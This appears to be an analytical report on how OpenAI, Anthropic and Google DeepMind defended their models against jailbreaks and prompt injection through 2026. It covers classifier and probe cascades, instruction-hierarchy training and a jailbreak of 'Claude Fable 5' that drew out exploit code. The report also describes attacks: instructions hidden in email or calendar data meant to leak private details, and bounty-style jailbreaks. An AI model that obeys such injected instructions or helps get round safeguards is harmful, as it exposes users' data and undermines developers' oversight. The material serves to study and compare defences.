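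Wallace and colleagues tested the model fairly, against a copy that had the same training except for the hierarchy examples. The model was up to 63% more robust against attempts to extract its hidden instructions, and up to 34% more robust against kinds of attack left out of its training, including jailbreaks. Its general ability held steady, but it handled harmless requests worse on two tests, one of which used requests that look like jailbreaks. Most of the attacks came from existing collections, and none were designed to beat the new model. Wallace and colleagues thought it was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

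*The Instruction Hierarchy* had six authors, all of whom worked at OpenAI. One of them, Eric Wallace, had studied attacks for years, and in 2019 he co-wrote a paper on phrases that make language models fail on many different inputs. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls *The Instruction Hierarchy* the first defence against prompt injection to retrain the model. That is doubtful, because Wallace and colleagues cite StruQ, which trained models to ignore every instruction in the user's input. StruQ's designers included Sitawarin and David Wagner, Carlini's co-author at Berkeley. OpenAI's method has more ranks of instructions than StruQ and lets the model follow lower-ranked instructions that do no harm.

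### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic put filters around its model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the model may and may not discuss. It allows explaining the properties of household chemicals, for instance, but not helping someone acquire restricted ones. A language model turned these rules into example conversations, and the team made more of them by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. The team then trained one classifier to read requests and another that reads Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it halfway.

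The team tested two versions, and the best-known result for each doesn't apply to the other. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack one of them, a very strict prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours nobody got all ten answers, even at half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, too often for any company to sell it.

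The practical version cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks that the team had held out of its training from 86% to below 5%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The bounty hunters never attacked this version. The team replayed some of their attempts against a similar one, which resisted them better than the prototype had, but acknowledged that people targeting that version directly might have had more success.

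Sharma and colleagues set ten questions because somebody making a weapon needs help with every step. In their simple model, an attacker as good as the best bounty hunter has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers to all $N$ steps is then

$$0.6^N$$

which is 0.6% for ten steps. The model assumes that the steps are independent. In practice, a person who gets one answer has probably found a method that will help with the next, so the real protection is weaker.

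### The cheaper successor

By January 2026 Anthropic had found weaknesses in this design, partly because each classifier saw only its own half of the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question. This made the system more robust but 50% more expensive, so they put cheaper checks in front of it. In the final design, a small program called a probe reads Claude's internal activity while it writes. This costs almost nothing, because Claude has already done the computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic on to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

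$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Paid attackers tried to get each design to answer eight weapons questions. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 1,000 queries | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
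|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in compute is too large to doubt, but refusals fell less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, while their own figure for the older design is 0.073%.

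The gain in robustness from the probe is uncertain. At the old rate of 0.019 per 1,000, attackers would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, and the chance of finding one or none would have been

$$e^{-3.7}(1 + 3.7) \approx 0.12$$

A result this good would therefore have come up about one time in eight even if the final design were no better than the old one. The three newer designs together had eight jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that reading both halves of the conversation helps. Experts outside the bounty programme also used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all the questions, for the design with a small and a large classifier. The counts leave these out.

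Neither paper lists Carlini, Nasr or Terzis as an author. The 2025 paper came out two months before Carlini announced his move. Ethan Perez, who helped supervise both projects, had co-written research in 2022 on using one language model to attack another. The classifiers therefore drew on some expertise in attacks, though not that of the researchers whose moves made news.

### Google DeepMind's training of Gemini

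The best example of adversarial machine learning researchers building a developer's defence comes from Google. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had 14 authors, all at Google DeepMind. They included Jamie Hayes, Sitawarin and Ilia Shumailov, as well as Nasr, Terzis and Choquette-Choo, who have since gone to Anthropic or OpenAI.

Google researchers studied an assistant that can read its user's email and calendar, and an attacker who wants private information such as a passport number. They built a large set of realistic conversations and used automated attacks to find hidden instructions that Gemini obeyed. They then trained Gemini 2.5 on responses in which the model ignored such instructions and did what its user had asked. They left the calendar tool out of the training examples to test whether the resistance would carry over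 to it.

Three attack programs adapted themselves to each model in an email scenario and a calendar scenario. Across the six combinations of program and scenario, their average success rate fell from 89% against Gemini 2.0 to 42% against Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues call this 47-point drop a reduction of about 47%. But an attacker would choose whichever program works best. The highest success rate among the three fell from 99.8% to 53.6% in the email scenario, and only from 100% to 94.6% in the calendar scenario.

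A weaker test would have given a much more favorable result. When the team replayed 1,799 attacks it had designed for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%, and the team warned that relying on this test alone would have led it to the wrong conclusion. Defenders had made that mistake for years, but this team, which was full of experienced attackers, avoided it. This may be the clearest benefit of the hiring in any of these papers, though it improved the measurement rather than the model.

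Adding a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, protected it more than the training did. With the warning, the best calendar attack succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0. Against Gemini 2.5, it succeeded 94.6% of the time without the warning and 6.2% with it. The warning is hard to use in a product because people sometimes want an assistant to send their private details to somebody they trust.

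Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss in Gemini's other abilities, and this kind of training does not raise the cost of each answer. Their before-and-after comparison isolates the effect of the training less well than OpenAI's does, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways.

### How the defences held up in 2026

Prompt injection remained unsolved. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies*, from June 2026, describes the weakness as documented in nearly every setting where companies use language models. Nobody had published a way to train an instruction hierarchy with more than three or four levels. StruQ and MetaSecAlign also relied on retraining the model, and both failed almost completely in the 2025 re-test of twelve defences. Shi and colleagues write that academics agree training alone cannot fully solve the problem.

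Thousands of hours of human effort produced very little against Anthropic's classifiers, but AISI's automated attack succeeded, and it still worked in May. The bounty results remain useful because most people who misuse a chatbot don't have months to work on an attack, but the results were a poor guide to what an organised attacker could do.

### The jailbreak that preceded the suspension of Claude Fable 5

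Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same model, but the public got Fable, with heavy safeguards against its use for hacking, while a small group of partners got Mythos, with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

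Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon researchers stress-testing Fable documented a way to bypass its safeguards and obtain information that could be useful in a cyberattack, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The matter escalated after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, joined a previously scheduled call. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. According to Fortune, an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, and unnamed sources told Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. No public evidence supports either claim.

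Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the order, said that the government's letter gave no specifics and that the company had seen only a demonstration involving a few minor, previously known software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, said that the Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify a number of flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code.

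Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the Amazon report (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic had shown her the report, so she was not an independently chosen source, but she had little reason to risk her reputation for the company. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

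The jailbreak probably did little harm, because other models could do the same work. But the safeguards should have blocked these requests and didn't. Anthropic says it deliberately makes Fable refuse many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak may get some of those through without unlocking the dangerous ones. This is plausible, but outsiders would need Amazon's report to check it.

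Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. That figure covers only one known technique, and tests of this kind have misled defenders before. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just named among the models that could find the same flaws. If the company was right about the harm, the new classifier mainly reassured the government.

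Anthropic is now drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack needs, and how easily others could find the technique. This would improve on asking whether anyone has jailbroken a model, because someone nearly always has. But the companies drafting it sell or invest in the models it would apply to.

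### Comparing the developers

The developers' own figures can't be used to rank their models, because each company used different questions, attackers and definitions of success. Outside tests are better for comparison, and FAR.AI's July 2026 ranking put Anthropic's and OpenAI's models well ahead of Google's and xAI's.

The companies' order in that ranking does not match their hiring in any simple way. Google DeepMind had the largest known group of adversarial machine learning researchers in 2025, yet Gemini did much worse than Claude. Anthropic's lead over Google began before the departures from Google DeepMind that might have explained it. Claude was already far harder to jailbreak than Google's and OpenAI's models in the 2023 tests by Zou and colleagues, when Carlini and Nasr were still at Google.

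FAR.AI tested jailbreaks, whereas the work on Gemini dealt with prompt injection, and a model can resist one but not the other. Shi and colleagues point out that a model that never produces offensive text may still follow an instruction hidden in an email, because the instruction looks legitimate.

The testers have interests too, because they also work with developers. Gray Swan and AISI ran a public competition in attacking AI models in 2025, and both had red-teamed prototypes of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers. Gray Swan also sells its services to most of the companies whose models such contests compare. A developer can learn from the organisations that later compare its models with other developers'.

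### What the researchers worked on after they moved

Hiring a researcher counts as a gain for robustness only if they keep working on robustness. The public record is mixed on whether the best-known researchers who moved have done so.

| Person | Known work after joining a developer | Known work on the employer's own defences |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | OpenAI: catastrophic risks, then AI reasoning, then company strategy | None |
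| Nicholas Carlini | Anthropic: attacks on published defences, AI coding, finding software flaws | None |
| Milad Nasr | Google DeepMind: attacks and defences; OpenAI: attacks on published defences; Anthropic: finding software flaws | Gemini |
| Andreas Terzis | Google DeepMind: defences; Anthropic: finding software flaws | Gemini |
| Christopher Choquette-Choo | Google DeepMind: privacy and security tests; OpenAI: Alignment team | Gemini |
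| Zico Kolter | OpenAI: oversight of releases, as a director | None, though he can require changes |

Madry became known for his research on robustness, but none of his known work at OpenAI has been on it. Carlini's research on finding software flaws is somewhat relevant to safeguards. Anthropic put strict classifiers around Fable because of the model's hacking skill, and measuring that skill helps the company judge how strict the classifiers need to be.

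The three people known to have worked on a developer's own defences all did so at Google DeepMind, and all three have left. Gemini still benefits from the training they designed, but others will have to update that training when attackers adapt.

The table probably undercounts work on defences, because fixing a weakness in Claude before its release can take a researcher a month and produce no paper. Carlini said he was joining Anthropic to do this kind of work. Publication review probably adds to the undercount, so the researchers who moved may have shifted away from robustness less than their papers suggest.

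### Other explanations for the gains

Work on Gemini suggests that newer models do not automatically become harder to fool. Shi and colleagues found that models that are better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack, because they also follow the attacker's instructions better. They think Gemini 2.5's greater ability is probably one reason attacks in ordinary language remained so successful. Without its special training, Gemini 2.5 might have been no more robust than the older model.

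Better models did help Anthropic, since it builds its classifiers from them. Newer models and more efficient software made its larger classifier about three times cheaper. Putting a small classifier in front cut the cost by a further factor of about 1.8, and using a probe instead cut it by another eight. Together,

$$3 \times 1.8 \times 8 \approx 43$$

which matches the roughly fortyfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Most of the saving therefore came from the design. The basic idea of a probe had been in print since 2016, and similar filters for chatbots appeared in 2025, so Anthropic did not need to hire the inventors. It did need access to Claude's internals and engineers who knew the literature.

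Computing power is a stronger rival explanation. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that the larger ones caught more jailbreaks for the same number of false alarms. More training data helped as well. A developer with enough chips can therefore gain some robustness without new ideas. OpenAI has also studied whether models resist attacks better when they spend more computing power on each answer. Wallace and Xiao co-wrote that work, so at OpenAI at least, people who knew about attacks were also studying the effects of extra computing power.

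Commercial and political pressure best explains the timing. Anthropic built the 2025 classifiers to meet its own published safety commitments, and it had to reduce refusals from 44% before it could use them in a product. In the month before Fable's launch, it doubled the staff working on the model's safeguards by transferring people from other teams, which suggests it could expand this work quickly without recruiting well-known attackers. It had a new classifier ready within three weeks of the government's order.

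However, pressure and expertise are hard to separate, because a developer that expects to lose a product over a jailbreak has more reason to hire somebody like Carlini and to listen to him. The staff who transferred into this work at Anthropic also had to learn the subject from somebody. Some of what they needed was in print, including a 2019 guide to testing defences that Carlini and Madry helped write and that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Any developer could read the guide for free, whether or not it had hired either man.
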